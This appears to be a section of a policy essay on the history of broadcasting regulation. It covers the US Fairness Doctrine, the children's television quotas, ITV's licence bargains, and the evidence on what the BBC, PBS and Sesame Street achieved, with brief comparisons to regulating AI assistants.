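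Television may have lost programmes of this kind. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported a study by Essential Information, a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The study found that commercial stations gave 51% less time to programmes about public issues in 1988 than in 1979. The FCC had also dropped its programme guidelines for television in 1984, so the study does not show that repealing the fairness doctrine caused the fall. But the fall counts against the FCC's prediction that stations would cover more controversy without the doctrine.

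### What the doctrine did for local groups

Defenders valued the doctrine mainly because it gave people without money a way to answer people who had it. When the nuclear industry bought radio advertisements before a local vote, an anti-nuclear group threatened stations with complaints. Within days, every station that had carried the industry's advertisements was running the group's advertisements for free. Anti-smoking campaigners won a complaint against CBS over cigarette advertising, and stations then had to give free time to warnings about smoking. Neither group could easily have bought the same exposure, and in both cases the audience heard an argument that advertising income alone would not have put on the air.

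The doctrine also helped viewers challenge WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, that supported racial segregation and kept civil-rights views off the air. Black viewers in Jackson had previously had almost no way to hold the station accountable for its programmes. The United Church of Christ opposed the renewal of WLBT's licence. The FCC renewed it for a shorter term than usual, but in 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that members of the public had a right to take part in such cases. In 1969 the court cancelled the station's renewal.

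These gains depended on someone noticing a broadcast and knowing how to complain. The same threat that won free airtime for an anti-nuclear group also led stations in California not to sell airtime to the drinks industry. Whether the public gained from the stations' refusal depends partly on whether one thinks one-sided advertising is better than none.

Repeal is a weak explanation for partisan cable news, though the doctrine's defenders sometimes blame it. Fox News and MSNBC began in 1996, nine years after repeal. The doctrine covered broadcast stations and some programmes that local cable companies made themselves, but it never clearly applied to national cable channels. The Congressional Research Service thinks that applying it to cable would probably be unconstitutional. Even if it had applied, the doctrine would have had little effect on the choice of subjects, which Noy and Rao studied.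 A channel could have covered immigration every night and complied by inviting guests from both sides.

Repeal of the Fairness Doctrine matters more for talk radio, because the doctrine did apply there. A station that carried three hours of Limbaugh a day would have had to air other views as well. But according to the Pew Research Center, even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that criticized talk radio's tilt to the right, said that repeal did not adequately explain the tilt.

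### Why the penalty worked badly

Losing a licence puts a station out of business. That is far too severe a punishment for playing too many records, and it also deprives listeners of a station they may like. The FCC therefore forgave KIEV. Other owners could reasonably expect the same treatment, so the threat of losing a licence was not believable for ordinary poor service.

The threat was credible for controversial programmes because stations could not tell what would violate the fairness doctrine. A complaint meant paying for lawyers, and it could still be unresolved when a station's licence came up for renewal. Small stations had the most to fear, since a legal bill that NBC could easily afford might wipe out their profits. The doctrine therefore put the most pressure on stations that tried to cover difficult subjects, and very little on those that ignored them.

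Stricter enforcement would not have solved this. To punish stations for ignoring important issues, the FCC would have had to decide which issues mattered in every American town and monitor what each station broadcast. It did not have the staff, and officials with that power could easily have favoured their own side. Smaller, more predictable penalties would have been easier to impose, but stations would first have needed a rule clear enough to follow.

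A law requiring AI assistants to be "fair" or to "serve the user's interests", with a ban as the only penalty, would have the same weaknesses. A company could lower its risk by making its assistant refuse political questions or give bland answers to them. A regulator would be very reluctant to ban a service with a billion users for flattering them.

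## Did quotas and licence conditions work better?

Rules that required a set amount of a particular type of programme changed what stations broadcast more reliably than general duties did, but they were much less effective at making those programmes good. The clearest American case is children's television, because Congress passed a law without a minimum and the FCC added one six years later. In Britain, the private companies of the ITV network carried expensive news, regional and children's programmes for decades in return for very valuable licences.

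### A law without a number

The Children's Television Act of 1990 required the FCC to consider, when a station applied to renew its licence, how well the station had served children's "educational and informational needs". Congress treated children as a special case because it doubted that advertising would pay for enough educational programmes. The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) adds that these programmes split an already small audience by age, and that a station showing many of them is at a disadvantage to rivals that show few. Some US states now also treat children as a special case when regulating chatbots.

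Under the first rules, stations decided for themselves which of their programmes were educational. *TV Stations Faulted for Dearth of Educational Fare* (Walsh, 1992) reports that a campaign group found stations listing the cartoon *The Jetsons* and repeats of the old comedy *Leave It to Beaver* as educational. A Detroit station listed *GI Joe*, a violent action cartoon, saying its themes included "social consciousness and responsibility". A senator complained that a Cincinnati station had listed a talk show about parents who let their teenagers have sex at home (*Lawmakers Push New Rules for Children's TV*, Los Angeles Times).

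In *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming*, Kunkel and Canepa examined 48 stations that applied for licence renewal in 1992. The stations claimed to air an average of about three and a half hours of educational children's programming a week, more than the FCC would later ask for, but many of the programmes had doubtful educational value.

In 1993 the FCC suggested a guideline of two hours of educational programming a week. The stations' trade association replied that Congress had rejected quotas, Education Week (1993) reported. The association had also complained that stations did not know what counted as educational.

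### Three hours a week

In 1996 the FCC defined a *core programme* as one that had children's education as a significant purpose, lasted at least 30 minutes, and went out every week between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. The station also had to label it as educational on air and explain in a public report how it met the definition.

FCC staff could approve the children's programming part of a renewal application if the station averaged three hours of core programmes a week. A station with slightly less could still qualify with a mixture that included specials and short items. Any other station had to argue its case before the full commission. The guideline was therefore not quite a quota. A station that missed it faced delay and uncertainty before it faced any risk of closure, which made the threat far more believable than the one behind the Fairness Doctrine.

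A common minimum also reduced the disadvantage of showing children's programmes, because every rival had to give up airtime too. The US government's telecommunications policy agency supported a three-hour minimum partly for this reason (NTIA, 1996).

The act also limited advertising in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. Minutes are easy to count, so the FCC could fine broadcasters for small breaches. In 2022 it proposed fines for several broadcasters under this rule. The Spanish-language broadcaster Univision paid $300,000 to settle another case under the rule, according to TV Technology's *Univision Pays $300,000 to Settle FCC Investigation into Kidvid Violations*.

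### What stations did with the three hours

Stations mostly complied. In a January 2001 review, the FCC found that they were meeting the guideline. Jordan (2000), in *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?*, studied ten commercial stations in Philadelphia for the Annenberg Public Policy Center. These stations averaged 3.4 hours a week in autumn 1999, and only one fell short of three.

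That average is almost the same as the one stations had claimed in 1992. The biggest improvement was in scheduling. Before the rule, stations had shown some of the programmes at five in the morning. Afterwards most went out when children were awake, as Calvert and Kotler (2003) note when summarising the Annenberg research in *Lessons from children's television*.

Stations still kept these programmes away from their most valuable airtime. About a third of the Philadelphia hours were on Saturday mornings and another third on weekday mornings. Only 7% aired on weekday afternoons, when many children were watching, and none in the evening peak. The local CBS station moved two midday programmes 16 times each in 26 weeks to make room for sport. It moved one of them to 5 a.m. on Saturday, which did not count under the rule.

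Jordan's team also scored 135 episodes on whether each lesson was clear, central to the programme, suited to the intended age group and useful in a child's life, and added an overall judgement of quality. Many of the weakest programmes were about sport. One quiz for teenagers had a question on how to spell "commitment", and a cartoon about Sherlock Holmes had clues that the adult researchers struggled to follow.

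| Season | Highly educational | Moderately | Minimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–97, before the rule | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| 1997–98 | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| 1998–99 | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 1999–2000 | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| 2007–08, national sample | 13% | 63% | 23% |

The last row comes from a study by Barbara Wilson, Dale Kunkel and Kristin Drogos for Children Now, a campaign group. They sampled three episodes of each of the 30 most widely shown programmes in 24 American television markets. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Quality, quantity lacking in children's educational TV, study says* reports that 59% of stations offered only the minimum three hours. According to Youth Today, the group's report said the share of highly educational programmes had fallen by more than half in a decade. That comparison is shaky because the study used different criteria and a different sample from Annenberg's,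 but Annenberg's own figures for Philadelphia also fell.

One likely reason is that the large networks preferred stories about friendship and honesty to science or history. Annenberg's researchers generally gave such stories lower scores, but these still met the definition, which covered children's social and emotional needs as well as their intellectual ones. Almost any cartoon can end with friends making up after a quarrel, so a network could meet the definition with programmes that differed little from ordinary entertainment.

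The FCC was reluctant to judge quality because officials who rate programmes come close to censoring them. In 2015 it renewed three licences that a citizens' group had challenged, relying partly on evidence that experts had helped to develop the programmes (Broadcast Law Blog, *FCC Renews Television Station Licenses After Challenges on the Educational Nature of*, 2015). Expert help is easy to document but may be a poor guide to quality. In Philadelphia, Jordan found no significant difference in educational strength between programmes that credited consultants and those that did not.

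### Did children watch, and did they learn?

During the 1999–2000 season, Calvert and Kotler used a website to ask 631 American children aged roughly 7 to 13 which educational programmes they had watched and what they had learned from their favourite. The list included programmes on the commercial networks, the public broadcaster PBS and the cable channel Nickelodeon. National Nielsen data showed similar favourites and a similar fall in viewing among older children as the year went on.

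Children understood the programmes well. In a separate experiment, Calvert and Kotler showed children popular and unpopular examples and then tested them. Average scores on multiple-choice questions about the main content never fell below 72%. Older boys also understood the programmes, but were the most likely to stop watching them at home.

To see whether educational content made a difference, Calvert and Kotler compared what 43 children wrote about a favourite educational programme and a favourite made purely for entertainment. One boy wrote that he had learned nothing from *Pokémon*. Across the group, social and emotional lessons appeared nearly twice as often in the reports on educational programmes.

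These results suggest that the programmes could teach, but there was no comparison group of children living without the rule. Several of the most popular titles were also on Nickelodeon, which the three-hour rule did not cover. Over the season, though, the number of suitable programmes on Nickelodeon and PBS fell from 13 to 9, while the number on the commercial networks rose from 18 to 20. The rule may have protected programmes that a channel would otherwise have dropped.

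Calvert and Kotler found no relationship between Annenberg's quality scores and how much children liked or learned from a programme. This may be because 9 of the 16 programmes in the experiment had the same top score. Still, expert ratings are themselves a proxy, and a regulator that paid stations for high scores might get worthy programmes that children avoid.

Parents could not easily help children find educational programmes. Jordan cites a national survey in which only 45% of parents knew that stations labelled them on screen. More than half of the parents whose children regularly watched *Oprah* or *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* wrongly thought that these shows carried the label.

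By 2018 few children were watching these programmes. According to industry data in the FCC's *Children's Television Programming Rules; Modernization of Media Regulation Initiative* (2019), adults made up 95% of the audience on NBC and CBS stations, and about two thirds of viewers were over 55. Fewer than 90 children per station watched a typical programme through an aerial, though this figure excludes those who received the station by cable. The industry was also arguing for looser rules. Even so, a station could clearly comply in full while reaching hardly any children.

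### Univision's $24 million

The largest penalty followed a crude attempt to meet the guideline. From 2004 to 2006, 24 Univision stations counted *telenovelas*, serial dramas for a general audience, as educational programmes for children. The FCC's *Shareholders of Univision Communications Inc* (2007) calculates that each station may have fallen short by 309 hours over 116 weeks. Univision agreed to pay $24 million, or about $3,200 for each missing hour, and to follow a compliance plan.

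The FCC discovered this after outside groups complained. The United Church of Christ, which had earlier challenged the segregationist station WLBT, objected to the renewal of Univision's Cleveland licence, and a Latino media group raised similar objections in San Francisco. Because stations had to report in writing what they were claiming, FCC staff could then check the reports of all Univision's stations. They found the same dramas listed everywhere.

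The timing also gave the FCC unusual power. Univision's owners were selling the company for $13.7 billion and needed the commission's approval. The FCC renewed the licences and approved the sale in the same order. A fast settlement was worth far more to the company than $24 million, but a regulator cannot count on a firm needing quick approval for a sale.

### Looser rules in 2019

The FCC kept the children's programming total at 156 hours a year, an average of three a week, but gave stations more freedom over how to provide it. Up to 52 of those hours could be specials or short items, and programmes now counted from 6 a.m. (TV Technology, *FCC Changes Kidvid Rules, Giving Broadcasters Greater Flexibility*). Stations could put up to 13 hours a quarter on a secondary channel. They reported once a year instead of every quarter, and no longer had to air extra children's programmes for each additional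 channel they ran (CommLawCenter, 2019).

Supporters of the change argued that children had far more to watch than in 1990, including a full-time PBS channel, cable and online video. According to Fortune (2019), opponents answered that almost 16 million households relied entirely on an aerial for television.

The FCC cited Qubo, a free children's channel with 111 hours of educational programmes a week, as an example of how much children's programming was available. Its owner, ION, promised to stay committed to children whatever the FCC decided. Scripps bought ION and closed Qubo in February 2021. The FCC's 2019 rules may not have caused the closure, but ION's voluntary promise had lasted less than two years.

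### What Britain offered ITV

Britain tied similar duties to a much more valuable licence. ITV began in 1955 as a group of regional companies, and for decades nobody else could sell television advertising in their areas. Roy Thomson, who ran the Scottish company, compared the business to a licence to print money. In return, a public regulator required the companies to broadcast news, regional, children's and other programmes that advertising alone might not have supported.

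Whether a company will accept such a bargain depends on a simple comparison. Let $V$ be the extra profit that the licence brings, $C$ the net cost of the duties and $F$ what the company pays the government. It gains from holding the licence only if

$$V > C + F$$

Suppose a licence is worth £100 million a year and its programme duties cost £60 million. The government can collect almost £40 million in cash, or ask for more programmes and less cash. If competition cuts the value of the licence to £50 million, the company is better off giving it up, even if the government charges nothing. Makers of AI assistants hold no comparable licence, so a government that wanted them to provide costly services would have to require those services outright or offer something else of value.

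In ITV's early years, its companies had plenty of money to spare. In 1962 a committee chaired by the industrialist Harry Pilkington condemned much of their output as trivial. It rejected the argument that large audiences proved ITV was giving people what they wanted, because viewers can choose only from what channels offer. The committee wanted the regulator to plan the schedule and sell the advertising itself. The government refused, but it strengthened the regulator and imposed a levy on the companies' advertising income.

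ITV's regulator could credibly threaten to replace a company because it reviewed all the regional contracts together and invited rivals to apply. Viewers kept their channel under a new operator when the regulator replaced the company serving Wales and the west of England in 1967, and again when it dropped two companies in southern England in 1980.

Some fears about costly programmes proved wrong. ITV's companies were reluctant to give half an hour of peak time to news in 1967 and at first agreed only to a trial, but *News at Ten* became one of their best-known programmes. In 1999 ITV moved it to make room for uninterrupted films and drama. ITV still provided news, but fewer people watched its late bulletin at the new time. The regulator then pressed ITV to restore a ten o'clock bulletin on some nights.

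### A quality test before the auction

The Broadcasting Act 1990 put ITV's licences up for auction. A bidder that planned cheap programmes could afford to offer more cash, so the regulator first had to reject any bidder whose plans fell below a quality threshold. The threshold covered news, regional and children's programmes, among others. The winner's promises then became conditions of its licence.

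Granada kept its licence for north-west England with a bid of £9 million a year because a rival that had offered about £35 million failed the quality threshold. But exceeding the threshold usually gained a bidder nothing. Thames, one of ITV's leading programme makers, lost its London licence when Carlton outbid it by about £43 million to £33 million. Prices also depended heavily on who else bid. Central, which had no competitor in the Midlands, paid just £2,000 a year. Money that companies paid to the Treasury could not be spent on programmes.

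### When the children's quota went

The Communications Act 2003 kept firm quotas for ITV's news and current affairs but left the amount of children's programming largely to the company. ITV soon closed its children's production unit and removed most children's programmes from weekday afternoons on its main channel. From 2007 the new regulator, Ofcom, also restricted advertising for unhealthy food around children's programmes, which reduced the income from those programmes.

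The two causes are hard to separate. ITV began its cuts before the advertising restrictions took full effect, though it knew they were coming, and children were also moving to specialist channels. But removing the quota let ITV respond to lower income by dropping children's programmes, and the advertising restrictions gave it another reason to do so. By the mid-2010s the BBC supplied nearly nine tenths of new British children's programmes on the main public service channels. News on ITV kept its quota and survived similar commercial pressure.

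Even firm quotas shrank as digital television brought hundreds of competitors and ITV's licence lost value. In 2009, Ofcom cut ITV's minimum for non-news regional programmes to 15 minutes a week in England. Ofcom was probably right that the old duties had become too expensive, but regional viewers still lost the programmes.

The British and American records suggest that a quota changes output when officials can count what it requires, outsiders can check whether the firm has complied, and the firm has more to lose by refusing than by complying. Quotas work less well for qualities that are hard to define, because firms look for the cheapest programme that qualifies and the least valuable time to show it. Rules about time slots can prevent some of this, though each new rule leaves less room for good programmes that do not fit.

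### Channel 4, a public owner with advertisements

Channel 4, which launched in 1982, is publicly owned and carries advertising. It has no shareholders, and its mandate requires it to innovate and serve tastes that other channels neglect. It was set up to commission programmes from other companies instead of making its own.

At first the ITV companies sold Channel 4's advertising and paid for the channel through a levy, so it did not need to chase ratings for its own income. ITV, like the single owner in Steiner's model, also had little to gain if Channel 4 took viewers from ITV's own channel. Since 1993 Channel 4 has sold its own advertising, which makes it compete more directly for viewers.

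Channel 4's mandate did not keep it out of popular television. *Big Brother*, a reality show it broadcast from 2000 to 2010, drew large audiences and substantial income. Critics saw the show as a betrayal of the channel's purpose. But because the channel is publicly owned, it has no shareholders with a claim on such profits and can spend them on less popular programmes, including an hour of news each weekday evening.

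Channel 4 is publicly owned but still exposed to a weak advertising market, and it ran a deficit of about £52 million in 2023. Earlier that year, the government had dropped a plan to sell it. A buyer could have brought in new capital but would also have had reason to press for a lighter mandate.

### A new privilege for the streaming age

The Media Act 2024 is meant to restore some of the value that public service channels lost when airwaves stopped being scarce. Makers of major smart TV systems will have to give public service broadcasters' streaming apps suitable prominence. The broadcasters can also count programmes on those apps towards more of their duties. The act lets Channel 4 make its own programmes, another possible source of income.

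Prominence costs the government almost nothing and is valuable to a broadcaster when viewers start from the television's home screen, but many children start from YouTube. Ofcom's 2025 review of public service media, *Transmission Critical*, warned that public service programmes were becoming hard to find and called for YouTube to display them prominently on fair commercial terms. It wanted the government to be ready to legislate if YouTube and the broadcasters could not agree.

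## What did public broadcasters achieve?

In several countries, people who regularly watch public television news know more about current affairs than people who don't, but it is hard to show how much of this they learned from watching. The best causal evidence comes from *Sesame Street*, an American children's programme. How much a public broadcaster could achieve also depended on its funding and its audience, and both differed greatly between Britain and the United States.

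### Two designs

The BBC started in 1922 as a private company owned mainly by radio manufacturers and became a public corporation in 1927. Its constitution is a Royal Charter, which the government renews roughly every ten years. The charter gives the BBC a mandate to inform, educate and entertain, and makes a board responsible for running it. Ministers set the price of the television licence, which provides most of the BBC's income, but are not supposed to interfere with programmes.

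According to the National Audit Office's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement 2025-26*, people in Britain need a licence to watch any channel live or to use iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. Even a household that watches only ITV therefore pays for the BBC. The licence cost £174.50 in 2025–26. The BBC's main British channels carry no advertising, so the BBC loses no income that week if one of its dramas fails.

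The United States had no national system of public broadcasting until the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967. Before then, universities, school boards and community groups ran non-commercial stations on small budgets. The act set up the non-profit Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which received money from Congress and passed most of it to local stations. Congress did not want a government network, so it barred the corporation from running stations or making programmes itself. The corporation and the stations then created PBS to distribute programmes nationally. Stations such as WGBH in Boston make many of these programmes. Each station chooses its own schedule and raises money from viewers, businesses, foundations and state governments.

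The BBC's licence fee income in 2025–26 was about £3.9 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), or roughly £56 per person. US federal funding for public broadcasting was about $535 million a year, or roughly $1.60 per person, before Congress ended it in 2025. Donations and other income brought the American total to perhaps $9 per person. Britain's funding is not unusually high by European standards. German households pay a levy of about £190 a year, and Sweden spends more per person than Britain does, according to the British Academy (2026), which argues for more secure public funding.

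The audiences differed just as much. In 2007 the BBC's channels accounted for about a third of all television viewing in Britain, while PBS accounted for less than 2% in the United States. Money is only part of the reason. The BBC had no television competitor until 1955, so viewers were already used to watching it when ITV arrived. PBS had to win viewers from three rich commercial networks.

### Are people better informed where public channels are strong?

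James Curran and colleagues (2009) compared the United States, where commercial television dominates, with Britain, Denmark and Finland, where public channels have large audiences. In 2007 they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each country and analysed what the main channels and newspapers reported. Danes and Finns answered between 62% and 67% of the hard news questions correctly, the British 59% and Americans 40%. For example, 62% of Americans could not identify the Kyoto accords as a treaty on climate change, compared with 39% of people in Britain and about 20% in Denmark and Finland.

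The American results were especially poor among people with little education. Later work by Toril Aalberg and Curran found a similar pattern for interest in politics. In European countries with strong public broadcasters, people who cared little about politics still knew a fair amount about current affairs, while uninterested Americans knew very little.

A likely reason is that people in those European countries came across the news without looking for it. Aalberg and colleagues studied six countries over 30 years and found that Norway and Sweden, where public channels drew the largest audiences, broadcast the most news in peak viewing hours. The United States broadcast the least, and Britain was in between. A viewer in Oslo waiting for a drama to start might see ten minutes of news, whereas an American who wanted news at that hour had to look for it.

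Four countries are too few to show that television caused the difference. Denmark and Finland also have different schools and less economic inequality than the United States. Americans may have less reason to follow foreign affairs because their country is so large. The choice of questions matters too, since one was about the Kyoto treaty, which the United States had signed but never ratified.

### Do viewers of public news know more than their neighbours?

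Comparing people within the same country avoids many of these problems. *Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2012) did this in Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and South Korea. In online surveys in 2010, respondents answered 10 to 16 multiple-choice questions about the news, such as what job Angela Merkel held and why the golfer Tiger Woods had taken a break from tournaments.

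The table compares people who watched each kind of news at least five days a week with similar people who watched it less often. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.31 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to above about 62 of them.

| Country | Regular viewers of public news | Regular viewers of commercial news |
|---|---|---|
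| Norway | +0.47 | +0.12 |
| Japan | +0.46 | +0.24 |
| Britain | +0.31 | −0.30 |
| Canada | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| South Korea | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Italy | −0.11 | +0.14 |

Regular viewers of public news scored clearly higher in the first four countries. In Italy and South Korea they had no advantage, and the small differences may be due to chance. On hard news alone, regular viewers of commercial news did not score clearly higher than other people in any of the six countries.

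In Britain, Soroka and colleagues also looked at Channel 4, which is publicly owned but sells advertising. Its regular viewers scored 0.08 higher than similar people, which puts them between the BBC's viewers and ITV's. But only 141 people in the sample watched Channel 4 news that often, so the true effect could easily be zero.

The Italian result is a little surprising, because news programmes on RAI 3, a public channel, had more hard news than those on Berlusconi's Rete 4. But RAI 3 was only one of several public channels, and governing parties had long influenced appointments across the organisation. Italy's public broadcaster ranked last of the six on an index of legal independence, which covers matters such as who can appoint and dismiss executives. Britain's and Norway's ranked highest, and those two countries also had the widest gaps between viewers of public and commercial news.

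Funding showed a similar but weaker pattern. The Italian and South Korean broadcasters relied most on commercial income, and their viewers had no advantage. One explanation, from O'Mahen (2015), is that a public channel with a large subsidy has less need to compete for advertising, so it can cover public affairs thoroughly even if some viewers leave. If so, public ownership alone should achieve little.

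Soroka and colleagues studied only six countries, so they could not confirm either pattern statistically. They also could not separate the two, because the British and Norwegian broadcasters had both strong legal protection and plenty of public money, while Italy's had little of either. South Korea's main public channel also had about a quarter of all viewing, so a large audience was not enough.

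### Did these viewers already know more?

People who follow the news closely may choose public channels, in which case those channels would have well-informed viewers even if those viewers learned nothing from them. Suppose a town has 100 curious people who would score 8 out of 10 on a news quiz and 100 incurious people who would score 4, whatever they watched. If 75 of the curious and 25 of the incurious choose the public channel and the rest choose the commercial one, the public channel's viewers average 7 and the commercial channel's average 5.

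Soroka and colleagues tried to correct for this with *propensity score matching*. They used each person's age, education, interest in the news and use of newspapers and radio to estimate how likely that person was to watch public news regularly. They then compared regular viewers with people who were about as likely to watch regularly but didn't. This method works only if researchers have measured whatever makes people choose one channel over another. In the town above, they would have to match people by curiosity to remove the false two-point gap, because matching by age would leave it in place.

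The survey probably did not measure all the relevant differences between viewers. ITV's regular viewers scored 0.30 standard deviations below similar people. This is more likely because they were less interested in the news in ways the survey missed, or because they watched ITV instead of something more informative, than because ITV's news made them forget things. The BBC's viewers also did somewhat better on questions about sport and celebrities, as one would expect if they paid more attention to everything. In an ordinary regression on the same data, the Canadian advantage disappeared, though Britain still had the largest gap.

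Studies that follow the same people over time can better separate what viewers learn from the news from who chooses to watch it, and their results are mixed. In Norway, where the matched comparison showed the largest benefit, such a study by Anders Todal Jenssen found no evidence that public news taught viewers more than commercial news did. Another, in Denmark and the Netherlands, found that public broadcasting increased knowledge of the European Union in some circumstances. Well-funded, independent public news probably teaches people something, but less than the gaps in the table suggest.

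### What *Sesame Street* did for children

*Sesame Street* began in November 1969, mostly on the public stations that later made up PBS. The non-profit Children's Television Workshop made it to prepare young children for school, especially those from poorer families. The federal government and charitable foundations funded it. Researchers showed children trial segments while a second screen nearby displayed changing pictures, and recorded when the children looked away from the segment. They also tested what the children had learned. The producers measured attention, as a ratings analyst would, but did not treat it as proof that a segment worked.

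In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), the economist Melissa Kearney describes early efforts to test the programme. The Educational Testing Service, a non-profit, encouraged randomly chosen families to watch and planned to compare their children with others, but too many of the other children were watching as well. The researchers then went to Los Angeles and Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where most poor households could not receive the programme. They gave some of these households, chosen at random, the equipment to receive it. Children in those households did considerably better on tests at ages three and four.

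That trial could not show whether the benefit lasted. Kearney and Levine (2019), in *Early Childhood Education by Television*, studied the whole country, using differences in how well families could receive public television. American stations broadcast on either VHF or UHF. UHF signals did not travel as far and were harder to receive, so children in some counties where the nearest public station used UHF had little chance of seeing *Sesame Street*. Whether a family could receive the programme therefore depended on the local transmitter, not on how much the parents cared about education.

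There was no good record of how many homes each public station reached, so the economists used commercial stations to work out how coverage depended on a transmitter's power, height, distance and frequency. They then applied the result to the stations that carried *Sesame Street*.

Counties with good reception might have differed from the rest in other ways. Kearney and Levine therefore also compared children who were under school age in 1969 with slightly older children, who had already started school and gained much less from the programme. In an invented example, 20% of the older children in well-covered counties have fallen behind the normal school year for their age, compared with 16% of the younger ones. In poorly covered counties the figures are 22% and 21%. That one-point fall is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so without *Sesame Street* the figure for younger children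 in well-covered counties would have been 19%. The actual figure of 16% is about a sixth lower.

The actual estimate was similar in size. Good reception made children 16% less likely to fall behind in elementary or middle school, and boys gained most. The estimate is for the effect of being able to receive the programme, because the census does not record who watched it. It would be wrong if something else had improved schooling for the youngest children in the same counties, but any such influence would have had to match the transmitters' reach.

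The evidence on later life is much weaker. Kearney and Levine looked for effects on how long people stayed in education and how they fared at work, but most of their estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion or rule out a modest benefit.

Duquennois and Zeng used the same method in *Casting roles, casting votes* to look for political effects. They too found no effect on final education or income. The programme showed Black and white adults, women with jobs, and friendly neighbours who cooperated. Decades later, turnout was 4.2 percentage points higher among people who had been young enough to benefit and had lived in counties with good reception. These people also reported voting more often for women and for candidates from ethnic minorities, and the white people among them showed less bias against Black people on a psychological test.

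The turnout result is the firmest because the survey checked it against official voting records. The bias scores come from volunteers who took the test online and may not be typical. The findings contrast with those from Italy, where children who grew up with Berlusconi's entertainment channels became less active in civic life. Both studies compare places by when or how well they received a signal, so the opposite results are some evidence that what children watch matters, not just how much.

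*Sesame Street* is an exceptional case. In the early 1970s, more than half of American children aged two to five who could receive it watched it in a given week. Kearney doubts any single programme could have such a large effect today, because none reaches so many children.

### A large audience or distinctive programmes?

A public broadcaster has to reach many people to do much good. Suppose a serious documentary draws 300,000 viewers, and a popular drama about the same subject draws 3 million but teaches each of them only a fifth as much. The drama teaches twice as much in total. But a broadcaster that keeps choosing the larger audience may end up with dramas that teach nothing, which a commercial channel would have shown anyway.

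The BBC faced this choice soon after ITV began. By 1957 the BBC's share had fallen below 30% in homes that could receive both channels, and it is hard to justify charging every household for a service most of them ignore. The BBC responded partly with popular comedy and drama. In 1966 about 12 million people watched *Cathy Come Home*, a BBC play about a young family who become homeless. The play was both popular and serious, but a broadcaster can't count on finding many like it.

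Running several channels makes the choice easier. Since 1964 the BBC has been able to show a comedy on one channel and an opera on another. Like the single owner in Steiner's model, it gains little by showing the same kind of programme on two channels. Schedulers could also put a documentary between two popular shows and expect some viewers to leave the set on.

That trick depends on people watching whatever comes next. With streaming, someone can watch one drama after another and never see the news. Ofcom (2026) found that 26% of British viewers turn first to Netflix when they want something to watch, and 25% to the BBC. Still, 81% of British adults used at least one of the BBC's television, radio or online services in an average week in 2025–26, according to VideoWeek (2026). But someone who glances at one headline counts the same in that figure as someone who watches every night.

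The licence fee also pushes the BBC towards popular programmes. Fee income does not depend on the ratings for any one show, but households can legally stop paying if they give up live television and iPlayer. The number of licences fell by 539,000 in the latest year, to 23.3 million, and the government has not decided how to reform the fee. The more easily households can opt out, the more the BBC has to persuade them to stay, as a subscription service does.

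Critics ask why the public should pay for a hit such as *The Celebrity Traitors*, a reality game show that was the most-watched programme of 2025–26, when a commercial channel would gladly have shown it. The BBC's defenders answer that such programmes bring people to a service where they also find news, and that people who pay for a broadcaster are entitled to enjoy it. The BBC could test the first claim by checking how many people who come for the entertainment go on to watch anything else. If few do, the BBC has to justify the show's cost by the enjoyment it gives.

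PBS shows the opposite danger. Its stations did not need mass audiences, and they carried science, history and children's programmes that the commercial networks neglected, but most adults rarely watched these programmes. The stations depended on donors, and during fundraising drives they often replaced their usual schedule with nostalgic pop concerts and self-help lectures. Donations are a better measure than ratings of how strongly people feel, but they give most weight to viewers with money to spare.

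Neither broadcaster can easily calculate the right balance, because the benefits are hard to measure. In the British Academy's *Rethinking the Principles of Public Service Media for the Digital Society Roundtable*, experts noted that audience figures and critics' opinions are available, but effects on education and behaviour are much harder to capture. The BBC asks viewers how much they appreciated a programme, but viewers can enjoy a documentary without learning from it. The participants also argued that a public broadcaster must sometimes provide what people need rather than what they already want, though they accepted that "need" is difficult to define. Without a good measure of need, managers under pressure have an obvious reason to rely on audience size.

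### Do public channels raise their rivals' standards?

Supporters of the BBC often claim that it makes commercial television better. If the BBC shows excellent drama, viewers come to expect it, and ITV must match it or lose them. For most of their history, the BBC's income came from the licence fee and ITV's came from advertising, so they could compete for viewers without taking each other's money.

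ITV made many fine programmes, but its regulator required many of them, so the BBC may not deserve the credit. When ITV lost its firm quota for children's programmes in 2003, it cut them despite competition from the BBC.

The same episode can support the opposite claim, that public broadcasters crowd out their rivals. The BBC had launched two ad-free children's channels in 2002. A parent could reasonably prefer them, and every child who switched made ITV's programmes less profitable. But ITV's cuts had other causes too, so nobody can say how much of the decline the BBC caused.

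The evidence of crowding out is clearer in American radio. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel (1999) compared cities of different sizes and found that public classical stations tended to displace commercial ones in large cities, where the audience could support a commercial station. Small cities would probably have had no classical station without public money. Subsidies therefore added much more where the market would have provided nothing than where they mainly replaced a private station.

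In 2006 the BBC launched BBC Jam, a free online learning service for schoolchildren, with a budget of £150 million. Commercial educational publishers complained that they could not compete with a free product, and the BBC suspended the service the following year. Children lost material that the public had already paid for, but the publishers' complaint was reasonable, because a company deciding whether to spend money on a new product has to consider whether a public body might soon give away something similar.

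Public broadcasters do not seem to reduce the total income of a country's commercial broadcasters. The British Academy cites research that found that countries with higher public broadcasting income per person also had higher commercial broadcasting income per person, even after allowing for national wealth. Annika Sehl, Richard Fletcher and Robert Picard (2020) also found little or no evidence of crowding out when they compared European countries. These are correlations, and they may arise because some countries have more demand for television of every kind. National totals can also hide damage to a small publisher or a specialist channel.

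A public broadcaster's source of funding can affect both its rivals' income and its own programmes. The British Academy opposes advertising on the BBC because it would take income from commercial channels and newspapers that rely on the same advertisers. The BBC already competes with them to some extent through UKTV, its group of commercial channels, whose share of the advertising market grew in 2025–26. If the BBC relied more on advertising to make up for falling licence payments, it would take more money from its rivals and have more reason to copy their programmes.

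## What went wrong with public funding and political oversight?

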